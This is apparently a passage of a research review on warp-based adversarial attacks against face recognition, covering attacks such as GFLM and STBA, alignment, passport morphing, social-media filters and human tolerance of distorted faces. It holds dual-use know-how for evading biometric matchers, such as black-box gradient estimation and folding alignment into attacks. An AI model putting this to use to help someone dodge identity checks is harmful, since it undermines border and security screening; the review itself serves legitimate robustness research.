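RAF shows that a commercial service can fail to name a well-known face after a modest, ready-made warp. However, the task was to name a celebrity, not to verify a claimed identity, and a naming service can fail by returning no name. *OODFace* (2024), a benchmark of face recognition on degraded images, tests three commercial services on a non-adversarial corruption called "facial distortion". The services rejected between 7.8% and 13.5% of the distorted inputs. With rejections counted as errors, their accuracy fell from 98.0–99.8% on clean images to 76.1–89.2% on distorted ones. For all three,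 more than half of the loss came from rejections. Some of RAF's dodges could be the same kind of failure, which needs no adversarial search.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

An attacker who can see a system's scores can estimate which way to change a warp. Liu, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *STBA*, do this for classifiers of everyday objects. In each round they draw $n$ random displacement fields around their current best guess, warp the image with each one, and ask the classifier for its scores. The estimated gradient is

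$$g=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\hat L_k\,\epsilon_k$$

where $\epsilon_k$ is the random part of field $k$ and $\hat L_k$ is its loss, rescaled so that the average over the batch is zero. The loss here is low when the attack is close to success. For example, suppose a random shift of 0.2 pixels to the right gives a rescaled loss of 1 and the same shift to the left gives −1. Then $g$ is $(1\times0.2+(-1)\times(-0.2))/2=0.2$, which points right, towards the higher loss. The attack steps the other way.

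STBA separates the photograph into a blurred version and the fine detail that the blur removes, warps only the detail, and then adds the blurred version back. This makes the change harder to see. The result is not a pure warp, because an edge's fine detail moves while its blurred part stays where it was.

With up to 1,000 queries per image, STBA fooled 16 ordinary networks on between 95.9% and 100% of images. Its lead over the noise attacks in the comparison is weak evidence about which kind of change is more effective, because those attacks had a pixel budget of 0.05 while STBA had only a limit on its shifts. Liu and colleagues did not test face matchers. A face login system would be harder to attack this way, because it usually returns only a yes or no and would probably lock the attacker out long before 1,000 attempts.

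### Attacks on faces that move nothing

Several black-box attacks on faces have names or aims that suggest warping but work in other ways. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *Geometrically Adaptive Dictionary Attack on Face Recognition*, use geometry only to decide where to put noise, and they don't move the features of the face. They fit a three-dimensional model to the face, compute the noise on a flattened map of its surface, and project it back onto the photograph. This keeps the noise off the background and lets them reuse noise from one face on another. At 1,000 queries, their attack nearly halved the L2 norm of the noise needed for dodging on one dataset, compared with an earlier attack.

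Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space*, also leave every facial feature in place. Their "extended space" combines noise with a change in the portrait's lighting, and they mention pixel-moving attacks only as earlier work. The attack aims to stop face-swapping software from extracting a person's identity and uses eight open-source recognition networks as substitutes.

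The recent method most similar to Amora is Le and Woo's *Machine Pareidolia* (2026), which changes a person's expression so that recognition systems match the face to someone else. It fine-tunes a generative model for the target identity and the new expression together. Like StyleGAN, the model redraws the face, so it can change skin texture and shading as well as shape. A successful attack therefore doesn't show that moving the facial features alone would have fooled the system.

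### Passport morphing

Amora, short for "adversarial morphing attack", is very different from what border agencies call morphing. Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, define a morph as two or more faces blended into a single photograph. Two people can share one passport if the photograph matches both of them, whereas dodging aims to prevent a match.

A traditional morph does contain a warp. Ferrara and Franco (2022), in *Morph Creation and Vulnerability of Face Recognition Systems to Morphing*, describe the process as moving the landmarks of both faces to positions in between and then mixing the colours:

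$$I(p)=(1-b)\,I_0\big(w_0(p)\big)+b\,I_1\big(w_1(p)\big)$$

$I_0$ and $I_1$ are the two photographs, $w_0$ and $w_1$ are the warps that bring them to the common shape, and $b$ is the share of the second person's colours. When $b$ is zero, the result is only a warp of the first photograph.

Ferrara and Franco varied the warp and the blend separately, with 560 images for each combination, and tested three commercial matchers at a FAR of 0.1%. On average, these percentages of images matched both people:

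| | No warp | Warp halfway to the second person |
|---|---|---|
| No blending | 1.1% | 3.1% |
| Equal blending | 78.5% | 94.2% |

Warping one person's face halfway towards another's geometry almost never made it match both people, while blending the colours without warping usually did. This suggests that it is difficult to impersonate someone on a commercial matcher by moving landmarks alone, at least with a warp not optimised against it. The test is less informative about dodging, because an image that no longer matches its owner and an image that doesn't match the second person both count as failures.

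## How warped faces fare against aligned, modern matchers

GFLM fooled the closed-set classifier it was designed for on 99.96% of photographs. When other researchers ran it against five matchers that compare embeddings and apply a threshold, it succeeded in only 3% to 29% of comparisons. The arithmetic of alignment and the details of the test both suggest that other causes contributed more to this drop than alignment did.

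### What alignment removes from a warp

Alignment uses four parameters to fit the ten coordinates of the five landmarks. It cancels any shift, rotation or resizing of the whole face, but landmark movements in the six remaining independent directions can persist. If a warp moves the landmarks by small random amounts, alignment removes an average of 40% of the squared displacement.

Features outside the five landmarks do not affect the fit, so alignment does not correct a warp that narrows the jaw or raises the eyebrows but leaves the eyes, nose tip and mouth corners in place.

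Moving one eye affects the whole crop, because the software fits all five landmarks together. Suppose the template puts the nose tip at (0, 0), the eyes at (−18, −20) and (18, −20), and the mouth corners at (−15, 20) and (15, 20). The units are pixels on a 112-pixel crop, and the second coordinate increases downwards. A face fits this template exactly until an attacker moves the right-hand eye outwards by 5 pixels, to (23, −20). The best fit now shrinks the whole face by 3.7%, turns it by 2.1 degrees and shifts it about a pixel to the left:

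| Landmark | Moved by the attacker (pixels) | Distance from the template after alignment (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| Right-hand eye | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Left-hand eye | 0 | 1.7 |
| Nose tip | 0 | 1.0 |
| Right-hand mouth corner | 0 | 1.5 |
| Left-hand mouth corner | 0 | 0.4 |

Alignment halves the eye's displacement but moves the other four landmarks slightly out of place. The sum of the five squared displacements falls from 25 to 12.4. Alignment also shrinks and rotates the chin, cheeks and hairline, so the network receives a slightly tilted face with a smaller distortion around one eye.

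A matcher has to tolerate slight tilts and shifts anyway, because landmark detectors are imprecise. On ordinary portraits 256 pixels wide, Parlayıcı and colleagues found that the MTCNN and RetinaFace detectors disagreed by 3.24 pixels, or about 1.8 pixels on the aligned crop. Better detection still improves matching. *RetinaFace* (2019) reports that replacing MTCNN with RetinaFace raised ArcFace's accuracy at matching front views to profiles from 98.37% to 99.49%, removing about two-thirds of the errors.

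Alignment can undo little of what GFLM can do. The attack cannot rotate a face, and only three independent combinations of its 17 adjustable numbers move the whole face sideways, move it up or down, or resize it. Alignment cannot undo the other 14 independent kinds of change, although a particular warp might consist mostly of the three it can undo.

### GFLM against five matchers

Deb and colleagues ran the test for *AdvFaces* in 2019, and Deb and colleagues published the same figures again in *AdvBiom* in 2023. They took about 9,000 photographs of 1,680 people from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW). Each comparison paired an altered photograph with another photograph of the same person, and the attack succeeded if the score fell below the threshold for a FAR of 0.1%. The table gives the share of 484,514 comparisons in which each attack succeeded:

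| Matcher | GFLM | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 23.3% | 99.7% |
| SphereFace | 29.5% | 99.3% |
| ArcFace | 3.4% | 33.3% |
| Commercial matcher A | 8.9% | 18.7% |
| Commercial matcher B | 5.1% | 1.5% |

PGD did much better than GFLM on the three research networks and about twice as well on commercial matcher A, but GFLM did better on commercial matcher B. The paper does not name the commercial products but describes B as one of the top performers in NIST's ongoing evaluation.

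The PGD result for matcher B also gives a rough upper limit on how many comparisons would fail without any attack. Noise is unlikely to make two photographs of the same person match better, so the ordinary failure rate is probably no higher than 1.5%. The warp would then account for at least 3.5 percentage points of GFLM's 5.1%, which is a small but real effect on a strong commercial product.

The comparison between the two attacks is uneven. The PGD images contained far more visible noise, as their SSIM of 0.29 suggests. But the PGD software was built for impersonation, so Deb and colleagues steered each face towards a randomly chosen stranger, which is harder than preventing a match with its owner. A version built for dodging might have transferred better.

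The number of comparisons also makes the test look broader than it is. Deb and colleagues later described the 484,514 pairs as all possible pairs of photographs of the same person. LFW contains 530 photographs of George W. Bush, which form 280,370 pairs if each photograph in a pair is altered in turn. About 58% of the comparisons would therefore involve Bush, and the success rates would depend heavily on how well the attacks work on his face.

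### Two thresholds for ArcFace

*AdvBiom* gives two ArcFace thresholds for the same FAR of 0.1%: 0.36 in the captions of its example images for FGSM, PGD and GFLM, and 0.28 in a footnote to the main results. The example GFLM face scores 0.33 against the original photograph, so the attack succeeds at the 0.36 threshold, because the faces no longer match, but fails at 0.28.

The success rates in the table were almost certainly computed with a threshold of 0.28, since *AdvFaces* uses that threshold throughout and reports the same rates. The example would count as a failure at 0.28, so it is poor evidence that GFLM defeats ArcFace. A threshold of 0.36 would also have raised GFLM's 3.4% success rate, but the paper does not report how many scores fell between the two thresholds.

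### A second test with a very different result

*FaceGuard* (Deb, Liu and Jain, 2020) retested GFLM on ArcFace with the same number of LFW pairs. This time 32.0% of the comparisons failed, more than nine times the earlier rate. Without an attack, 0.18% failed.

| | *AdvFaces* | *FaceGuard* |
|---|---|---|
| ArcFace threshold | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| GFLM success rate | 3.4% | 32.0% |
| GFLM average SSIM | 0.82 | 0.55 |
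| PGD success rate | 33.3% | 95.1% |
| PGD average SSIM | 0.29 | 0.89 |

Three things changed at once, including the threshold, which was higher and so made dodging easier. The warps were probably also much stronger. SSIM is a poor way to compare a warp with noise, but its fall from 0.82 to 0.55 for the same attack suggests larger movements.

The third change is that Deb and colleagues designed the *FaceGuard* attacks to evade ArcFace, whereas the earlier attacks relied on transfer from other networks. PGD's noise became both fainter and more successful, as one would expect from direct access to the target. GFLM also became more successful, but its images became more distorted, so it is unclear how much direct access helped.

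ArcFace rejected few of the moderate GFLM warps computed on another network, but about a third of the stronger warps aimed at ArcFace itself. Even then, GFLM was far less effective than PGD, which also left the images closer to the originals as measured by SSIM.

### Why the success rate fell from 99.96%

Open-set scoring probably explains much of the fall. GFLM stops as soon as the classifier ranks another identity above the true one, when the warped face's embedding may still be close to the true person's. A face that fools a closed-set classifier can therefore still score well above the threshold as a match for the true person in a system that uses one.

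The original GFLM images did not necessarily go well past the boundary, even though the classifier gave the right person a probability of only 1.2% on average. Classifiers turn small differences in score into large differences in probability. If one wrong identity takes almost all the remaining probability, its logit is about 4.4 higher than the right person's. A classifier that multiplies cosines by 64, as ArcFace does in training, reaches that gap when the two cosines differ by 0.07. The original classifier used a different scale, so this shows only that a probability near 1% need not mean a large change in the embedding. Amora's results also suggest this, since its strongest warp had about half as much effect on an open-set ResNet50 as on the closed-set version.

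Even GFLM's 23.3% on FaceNet depends on transfer, so it is not a plain white-box result. GFLM needs class probabilities, which a matcher does not provide. According to the appendix of *AdvFaces*, Deb and colleagues trained a face classifier on LFW, computed the warps against it and scored the images with the five matchers. GFLM did slightly better on SphereFace than on FaceNet, whereas PGD, which had direct access to FaceNet, did best on FaceNet.

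The substitute classifier may have weakened the attack as well. The test set averages five or six photographs for each of its 1,680 people, compared with about 47 per person in CASIA-WebFace, which was used to train the original classifier. A classifier trained on so few examples might misclassify a face after a very small warp, and GFLM would then stop too early. But GFLM took 3.22 seconds per image in this test and 0.25 seconds in the original one, which could mean many more steps and larger warps, or just slower software. Neither paper reports how far the landmarks moved.

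The effect of alignment is harder to assess because it depends on when the faces are aligned. Deb and colleagues describe detecting five landmarks with MTCNN, aligning each photograph and resizing it to 160 by 160 pixels. They do not mention aligning the faces again after the attack. If they warped the aligned crops and passed them directly to the research networks, alignment did not undo any of the warping.

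GFLM succeeded more often on both commercial matchers than on ArcFace, which suggests that alignment is not the main protection. Commercial products normally detect and align any image they receive, so these matchers were the most likely to have realigned the warped faces. Alignment may still have reduced GFLM's effect on them.

Better training may explain the gap between ArcFace and the two older research networks, since a network trained on more varied photographs of each person may tolerate more movement of the facial features. Deb and colleagues attribute GFLM's low success to current matchers being "robust to such geometric deformation", which mostly restates the result. PGD was also much less effective against ArcFace than against SphereFace, so ArcFace may be harder to fool with any attack computed on a different network.

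An experiment could separate these causes by computing warps directly against ArcFace's cosine score, with a fixed limit on landmark movement. Scoring the same images with and without a second alignment would isolate the effect of alignment. Repeating the attack on a substitute network would isolate the effect of transfer.

### How much an unaligned test can distort results

The evidence on alignment is better for pixel attacks than for warps. Parlayıcı and colleagues scored the same altered photographs twice, once after shrinking the whole photograph to the network's input size and once after detecting, aligning and cropping the face. They tested noise and synthetic make-up but no warps, so their figures show how misleading an unaligned test can be, but don't measure how well warps survive alignment.

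The table shows dodging success for three attacks. MI-FGSM, which is related to PGD, spreads its noise over the whole photograph. The "allocation attack" puts more noise on the face. TIP-IM computes its noise on an aligned crop and then pastes the crop back into the photograph.

| Attack and networks tested | Whole photograph | Aligned crop |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM, four older networks | 54.8% | 24.4% |
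| Allocation attack, four older networks | 92.9% | 86.0% |
| MI-FGSM, three newer networks | 40.9% | 1.9% |
| Allocation attack, three newer networks | 75.5% | 35.1% |
| TIP-IM, four older networks | 17.8% | 42.9% |

Testing on unaligned images overstated the success of MI-FGSM and the allocation attack, especially on the newer networks, which none of the attacks had used as substitutes. TIP-IM, by contrast, more than doubled its success on aligned crops. An attack does best when the test prepares the image the same way the attacker did.

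To find the cause, Parlayıcı and colleagues added the parts of the alignment process one at a time. MI-FGSM lost 4.7 percentage points to cropping, 1.5 to rotation and 26.6 to the change in how the software sampled the pixels. Moving the sampling points by half an output pixel, with no other change, weakened MI-FGSM by 55.5 points on one network. The same shift weakened the allocation attack by at most 3.5 points on any network, because its noise is smoother.

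A smooth landmark warp should also survive this kind of resampling, because shifting the sampling points by half a pixel does not restore the original shape of the nose. Dense warps such as stAdv may be more fragile, because they can depend on very small shifts along sharp edges. Both predictions still need testing. Alignment can also weaken a warp by cancelling part of its movement, a problem that largely does not affect noise.

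The altered photographs shifted the detector's landmarks by 2.56 pixels. The resulting misalignment raised MI-FGSM's success by 1.8 points and the allocation attack's by 3.8 points. A warp moves the landmarks deliberately and could have the same side effect, although these gains are small.

Commercial services gave similar results. On Face++, MI-FGSM hid 13.1% of faces, close to the 13.0% that a laboratory test with alignment had predicted and far below the 72.0% predicted without alignment. On Amazon's Rekognition, two attacks with predicted rates of 100% and 72% achieved 18% and 8%. Dabouei and colleagues do not mention realigning their warped faces, so their 99.96% is an unreliable guide to results on a deployed system, even apart from the closed-set scoring.

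An attacker can recover much of the success lost to alignment by including the alignment step when computing gradients. Parlayıcı and colleagues did this in about half of the iterations and used the whole photograph in the rest. On aligned crops, this raised MI-FGSM's success rate from 24.4% to 74.6% and the allocation attack's from 86.0% to 98.2%.

The same approach should work for warps, because the spline, the alignment and the network all have usable gradients. The attack would then concentrate on movements that alignment does not cancel, since the rest would have little effect on the score. The GFLM results for modern matchers are therefore not an upper limit on what landmark attacks can achieve, because the attack that produced them did not account for alignment or the match threshold.

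### What ordinary face filters do to recognition

Face filters on social media also change the shape of faces, but they aren't designed to fool a matcher. Ozturk, Conwill and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for the Study of the Effects of Facial*, applied 125 filters from Instagram, Snapchat, Meitu and Pitu to 3,000 photographs of 1,000 people, then compared the filtered photographs with unfiltered ones of the same people. They used AdaFace for the main results because it separated people best of the five recognition networks they tried.

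They measured accuracy with a statistic called d-prime:

$$d'=\frac{m_1-m_2}{\sqrt{(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)/2}}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the average scores for pairs of the same person and pairs of different people, and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations. A higher value means that the two groups of scores overlap less. The table also gives the share of same-person pairs that AdaFace rejected at a FAR of one in 10,000:

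| Photographs | d-prime | Same-person pairs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 12.66 | not reported |
| Five least harmful Instagram filters | 12.06 | not reported |
| Five most harmful Meitu filters | 8.69 | 0.3% |
| Five most harmful Instagram filters | 4.59 | 21.7% |
| Five most harmful Snapchat filters | not reported | 75.6% |

The published table gives the Instagram rejection rate as "0.217%", but this must be the fraction 0.217 with a stray percent sign, meaning 21.7%. If both groups of scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread, a FAR of one in 10,000 puts the threshold 3.72 standard deviations above the average for strangers. With a d-prime of 4.59, that threshold is only 0.87 standard deviations below the average for same-person pairs, so the matcher would reject about 19% of those pairs, which is close to 21.7%.

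The five most harmful Instagram filters all drastically changed the shape of the face. The five least harmful sometimes changed its colours but not its shape. Only one Meitu filter in the study changed the shape significantly, and it was the most harmful Meitu filter. Ozturk and colleagues conclude that a filter's effect on recognition depends mostly on how much it alters facial geometry.

The number of pixels an Instagram filter changed was a poor guide to the damage it did. Filters that visibly changed fewer than 20% of the pixels had an average d-prime of 7.99, while those that changed 60% to 80% averaged 11.37, and a higher d-prime means less damage. Enlarging the mouth alters the face's proportions while changing only a small area of the image, whereas a colour filter can change most of the image without moving anything.

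These results show that AdaFace, a newer matcher than ArcFace, still depends on facial geometry. But the filters that harm recognition most are comic distortions that any viewer would notice, and many filters combine reshaping with make-up, colour changes or objects that cover the face. Ozturk and colleagues do not report how far the features moved in pixels, so the results do not show how large a warp must be before recognition starts to fail. They also did not test warps computed against the network, so their study does not update the GFLM results from 2019 and 2020.

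Milder edits can also make matching less accurate. *On the Effect of Selfie Beautification Filters on Face Detection and Recognition* (2021) describes an earlier test in which a commercial matcher and an open-source one performed considerably worse on retouched photographs. Retouching can move or resize facial features, but it also smooths skin and changes colours, so the test does not isolate the effect of warping.

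Applying the same filter to both photographs makes photographs of different people score higher against each other, and the overall separation is about as poor as when only one photograph has a filter.

A simple correction worked much better for some filters. For each filter, Ozturk and colleagues trained a linear formula on 700 people to convert the embedding of a filtered face into an estimate of the unfiltered one, then tested it on 200 others. The rejection rate fell from 21.7% to 1.5% for the five worst Instagram filters and from 75.6% to 39.1% for the Snapchat filters. This suggests that a fixed filter changes many people's embeddings in a similar way. An attack such as GFLM computes a different warp for each face, so a defender would have no single filter to identify, and this kind of correction would probably work less well.

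## Whether a warped face still shows the same person

A dodging attack exposes a matcher's mistake only if people still see the same person in the altered photograph. Faint noise rarely makes the person's identity doubtful, but a warp can, because it changes the proportions of the face, which differ from person to person.

### Why the matcher might be right

Suppose two sisters look alike, except that one's nose is four pixels wider in a 112-pixel crop. If an attacker widens the narrower nose by four pixels, the result is close to a photograph of the other sister. A matcher that compares this image with the original and outputs "different people" has made no obvious mistake, but the attack's success rate counts that output as an error.

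This objection applies especially to Dabouei and colleagues. They write that "the geometry of the face is unique". But if geometry identifies people, changing it removes some of the evidence for the original identity, and a good recogniser should become less confident. They also describe adversarial examples as visually similar to the originals, but GFLM has no limit on displacement that would guarantee this.

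The objection that a warped face may no longer show the same person does not apply to a warp that nobody can detect, since people who cannot tell two pictures apart must see the same person in both. It matters for larger changes, such as Amora's strongest smiles.

Someone running a watchlist may not care whether a warped face still looks like the same person. If a wanted man warps his photograph and the system misses him, the system has failed. But he could also evade it by submitting a photograph of his cousin, and nobody would call that a flaw in the network. Claiming that the network fails where a person would not requires evidence that people still recognise the man in the warped photograph.

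### Stretched and slanted faces

The usual reply is that people recognise faces through severe distortion. In 2002, Hole, George, Eaves and Rasek stretched photographs vertically and asked viewers whether the faces were familiar. *Arguments against a 'configural processing' account of familiar face recognition* (Burton, Schweinberger and colleagues, 2015) reports that viewers were as fast and accurate with faces stretched to up to twice their normal height as with the originals. In the alignment template used earlier, the distance from eyes to mouth is about 1.1 times the distance between the eyes. Doubling the height raises that ratio to about 2.2, a far larger change than the difference between any two real people.

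Gilad-Gutnick and colleagues at MIT thinned or flattened photographs of celebrities. Removing as much as 80% of the width or height had almost no effect on how well people recognised them, according to Discover's *We're Good At Recognizing Distorted Faces*.

The evidence on shearing, which slants a rectangular photograph to one side, is less clear. Hole and colleagues found that it made recognition harder. Sandford, Burton and White (2013), in *Transparency of Geometric Distortions in Face Identity*, found that stretching, shearing and twisting faces affected response times but not accuracy. They report that accuracy held up for unfamiliar faces too, but their viewers only had to say whether each face was familiar. A stranger's face still looks unfamiliar when distorted, so a correct answer of "unfamiliar" doesn't show that the viewer could recognise the person despite the distortion.

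### How well people know a face's proportions

Sandford and Burton (2014), in *Tolerance for distorted faces*, tested whether people know the exact shape of a familiar face. They took photographs of 15 British celebrities, whom their British students knew, and 15 Australian ones, whom they did not. A program rescaled the width and height of each photograph separately, to random values between 50% and 200%. The students then dragged the corner of the window until the image looked right. The error is the difference between the final height-to-width ratio and the true one:

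| Experiment | Participants | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, all in frames of one size | 30 | 13.4% | 11.9% |
| Faces, in frames of varied sizes | 30 | 8.3% | 8.2% |
| Faces, repeated | 30 | 9.1% | 9.2% |
| Company logos | 30 | 15.8% | 34.0% |

Knowing the face never helped, and in the first experiment the students did slightly worse with the celebrities they knew. Knowing a logo halved the error, so the task can reveal an effect of familiarity. The students in the second experiment also resized plain squares, with an error of 5.7%, so clumsiness with the mouse explains only part of the error on faces.

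The eyes and mouth are 40 pixels apart on the alignment template, so an error of 8% to 13% in that distance is 3 to 5 pixels. People evidently accept a face with an error that large as correctly shaped. However, the experiment measured memory for proportions, and nobody asked participants whether the misshapen face still showed the celebrity.

The results also weaken Burton and colleagues' argument against the idea that the visual system undoes a stretch before recognising a face. They call the idea circular, because a viewer would need to know whose face it was to know its correct proportions. Yet the students brought strangers' faces to within 8% to 12% of the right ratio, presumably from a general idea of what faces look like. A rough correction can therefore come before recognition. If people cope with stretching this way, their tolerance may not extend to a warp that moves one eye, because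 no correction of the whole image would undo it.

### Moving one feature

Landmark attacks mostly change the face unevenly. Of the 14 independent kinds of change that survive alignment in GFLM, only one is a uniform stretch of the whole face. The other 13 move or resize features relative to one another, so the striking results on stretched faces are a poor guide to most of what the attack can do.

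In a 2006 experiment by Caharel and colleagues, summarised by Sandford and Burton, changing the distances between features in famous faces altered an early brain response but did not affect recognition. This is the closest evidence for known faces, and it supports the reply, though the summary does not include the sizes of the changes.

People are also poor at judging such distances. In a test that Sandford and Burton cite, viewers adjusted a line to match a distance in an unfamiliar face. Their average error was 11% for the distance between the eyes and 39% for the distance from eyes to mouth. Judging a distance is a different skill from recognising a person, so this is weaker evidence.

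Many of the other experiments that seem to show viewers are very sensitive to spacing used unnaturally large differences. In *Interattribute Distances do not Represent the Identity of Real World Faces*, Taschereau-Dumouchel, Rossion and colleagues (2010) used 515 photographs to estimate how much information about identity the distances between features carry. Earlier studies had exaggerated that amount by 376%. Viewers were poor at matching unfamiliar faces that differed only in these distances. Spacing alone therefore seldom tells people who someone is, and the two sisters are an unusual case. A warp that pushes spacing well outside the normal range is more likely to make a face look odd than to make it look like another person's.

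Skin and colouring seem to matter more than shape. Burton and colleagues describe experiments that wrapped the surface appearance of one person's face around the three-dimensional shape of another's. Viewers judged identity almost entirely by the surface. A warp carries skin texture and colour with it, so most of what people use to recognise someone they know should survive. This is probably the best argument that a moderately warped face still shows the same person.

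Recognition of warped faces has limits, even when the faces are familiar. In *The influence of visual distortion on face recognition*, Dear and Harrison (2022) applied graded, uneven distortions that imitate a disorder in which faces appear warped. Recognition of familiar faces varied systematically with the distortion settings and the size of the face.

In *Facing distortion*, Cui and Bex (2025) used a similar method on unfamiliar faces, in the human experiment most like a dense warping attack. They filtered random noise to produce smooth displacement fields, with patterns that repeated between 1 and 32 times across the face. Eight viewers saw one undistorted face and four warped ones, and chose the warped face that showed the same person in a different photograph. They varied the strength of the warp from trial to trial to find the level at which viewers were right 62.5% of the time, halfway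 between chance and a perfect score.

Viewers tolerated the least distortion when the pattern repeated 4 to 8 times, which Cui and Bex relate to the distance between the eyes. But Cui and Bex measured tolerance in wavelengths of the pattern, and on a 112-pixel crop one wavelength is 28 pixels at 4 repeats and 3.5 pixels at 32. The same tolerance in wavelengths is therefore eight times as many pixels at 4 repeats, so the result doesn't mean that warps at the scale of the eyes confuse people with the smallest shifts in pixels. They also gave every face the same distribution of brightness and colour, which removed some of the surface information that survives a real attack. And because viewers had to pick one of four faces, their choices don't show whether they would have said the two photographs showed the same person.

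### Friends and strangers

Most of the evidence for tolerance comes from faces the viewers knew. Viewers do much worse with unfamiliar faces, as Noyes and Jenkins (2017) showed in *Camera-to-subject distance affects face configuration and perceived identity*. They photographed 18 students from 0.32 metres and from 2.70 metres, in two sessions a week apart, and scaled every photograph to the same distance between the eyes. A face looks more convex from close up. Measurements from the nose to the mouth were smaller in the near photographs, but measurements from the eyes to the nose hardly changed.

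Viewers then had five seconds to decide whether each of 144 pairs showed one person or two. Twenty-three of them had never seen the students, and 22 had taken the same course for over two years. The table gives the share of correct answers:

| Viewers and pairs | Photographs from the same distance | Photographs from different distances |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers, pairs of one person | 97.3% | 69.3% |
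| Strangers, pairs of two people | 84.4% | 91.9% |
| Coursemates, all pairs | 98.8% | 96.7% |

A change in camera distance, with no attacker involved, led people who did not know the faces to reject 31% of true matches. The change made them more likely to answer "different" in general, so they did better on pairs showing two different people. That gain was only about a quarter of the loss on pairs showing the same person, so they also became worse at telling the two kinds of pair apart. The change hardly affected coursemates of the people pictured.

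Changing the camera distance warps the face and also alters which parts of the head are visible. The loss shrank when Noyes and Jenkins gave viewers valid cues to the distance. This suggests that people compensate for a distortion when they can see its cause, but an attacker's warp comes with no such cue.

The 31% is close to the 32% of comparisons that failed when Deb and colleagues attacked ArcFace with strong GFLM warps, but the tests are too different for the similarity to mean much. Still, a matcher that rejects about a third of strongly reshaped faces is not obviously worse than someone who doesn't know the person.

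People who know a face well seem to tolerate distortion but quickly notice another person's features. In *How familiarity warps representation in the face space*, Chauhan, Kotlewska and colleagues (2020) blended a face that the viewers knew personally with a stranger's. Viewers accepted a narrower range of blends as the known person than in a comparison that blended two strangers. Blending changes skin and colour as well as shape, so familiar viewers probably tolerate a pure warp better.

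The right human benchmark therefore depends on the system. A closed-set classifier trained on dozens of photographs of each person is roughly comparable to a friend, so FLM's 99.86% success rate looks like a real failure of the network if the warps were moderate. An open-set matcher with one reference photograph is closer to a passport officer looking at a stranger, and people make many mistakes when an unfamiliar face changes shape.

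### What the attack papers asked people

Dabouei and colleagues report no test of whether human viewers found the warped faces realistic or recognised the same person in them. The viewer studies of stAdv did not use faces, and they asked only about realism or visible changes. Neither measure shows whether identity is preserved, since a photograph of a celebrity stretched to twice its normal height looks absurd but is still recognisable, and a GFLM face could look natural but resemble somebody else.

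Asking people whether a warped face still shows the same person would cost little. *Subjective Face Transform using Human First Impressions* (2023), which presents a face-editing method, recruited 27 people online for a dollar each, plus a small bonus for speed. Each person saw 30 to 35 pairs of images, and the study counted identity as preserved if at least two of three people said a pair showed the same person. However, it paired each image with its neighbour on the scale of edits, so the strongest edit appeared beside a weaker edit, not the original. The identity could seem unchanged within every pair even if the strongest edit no longer looked like the person in the original.

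### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive test would give people and matchers the same pairs of photographs, with one photograph in each pair warped. The other should be a different, unaltered photograph of the same person, because viewers who see the source image can match the hair and background instead of the face. Warp size should be measured as the displacement left after alignment, and should increase in steps from zero to about 12 pixels on a 112-pixel crop. At each size, the test should include uniform stretches, movements of a single feature, random smooth fields, and warps computed against the matcher's own cosine score.

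The study would also need pairs of different people who look alike, some of them warped. Without these, a viewer who always answered "same" would appear to tolerate any warping. Viewers should rate their confidence so that the researchers can set human and machine thresholds at the same false accept rate. A rate of about 5% would be practical, since 0.1% would take thousands of judgements to measure. Half the viewers should know the people in the photographs.

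The useful result is the share of same-person pairs that the matcher rejects and people accept. For a warp of size $s$, the adversarial rate is

$$A(s)=P(\text{matcher rejects, people accept}\mid s)-P(\text{matcher rejects, people accept}\mid 0)$$

Suppose the matcher rejects 300 of 1,000 same-person pairs under a 4-pixel warp, and people also reject 180 of those 300, leaving 120 disagreements. If 10 such disagreements occur without any warp, subtracting them gives an adversarial rate of 11%, compared with a 30% attack success rate by the usual count.

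Researchers have already run the human part of such a test on artificial faces. In *Face dissimilarity judgments are predicted by representational distance*, people judged whether pairs of faces from a statistical face model showed the same person. They often said yes even when the two faces were moderately far apart in the model. People's acceptance of warped faces would therefore probably decline gradually as the warp grows, leaving some room for warps that fool the matcher but not people.

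Comparing computed warps with random ones would be the most informative. If both confuse people equally at 4 pixels but the computed warps fool the matcher far more often, the extra failures come from a weakness in the network. If the computed warps also confuse people more often, the attack has at least partly found the changes that make someone look like a different person.

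## How models trained against pixel noise fare against warps

Adversarial training on pixel noise protects a face classifier from some landmark attacks, but most of them still succeed. Dabouei and colleagues repeated their whole-face attacks on classifiers that had gone through one of three kinds of adversarial training. One kind uses FGSM noise and another uses PGD noise. The third, ensemble training, also uses noise computed for other networks. The table gives the share of photographs on which each attack succeeded:

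| Training | FGSM | stAdv | FLM | GFLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | not reported | 99.2% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| FGSM noise | 19.1% | 37.0% | 54.8% | 62.0% |
| Ensemble | 16.3% | 33.8% | 53.6% | 61.8% |
| PGD noise | 19.0% | 39.2% | 55.7% | 67.4% |

Training on PGD noise cut stAdv's success by about 60%, FLM's by 44% and GFLM's by a third. Xia and Li's bound predicts some benefit, since a network that reacts less to pixel values also reacts less to the pixel changes that a warp causes. The benefit is limited because moving a sharp edge by a fraction of a pixel changes pixel values by more than the usual noise budget.

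### What the comparison leaves open

The FGSM column makes the defence against noise look stronger than it is, because multi-step noise is harder to resist. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) reports that a network trained on L∞ noise of 8/255 classified 85.5% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, but only 51.0% under strong multi-step noise of the same size. The noise therefore fooled it on about 40% of the images it would otherwise get right. If the face test had included a multi-step attack such as PGD, the results for noise might have been much closer to those for warps.

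The attacks also had different limits, and no common measure covers all four. The paper doesn't state the noise budget. GFLM's lead over FLM could come from its lack of a displacement penalty, which matters more when a network is harder to fool and the landmarks have to move further.

GFLM had no limit on how far it could move features, so its failures probably reflect a cap on the number of steps. The attacks on single features also failed on some photographs, which points to the same cap. With more steps, the 67.4% success rate would probably rise, but some of the extra successes would be faces that people no longer recognise either.

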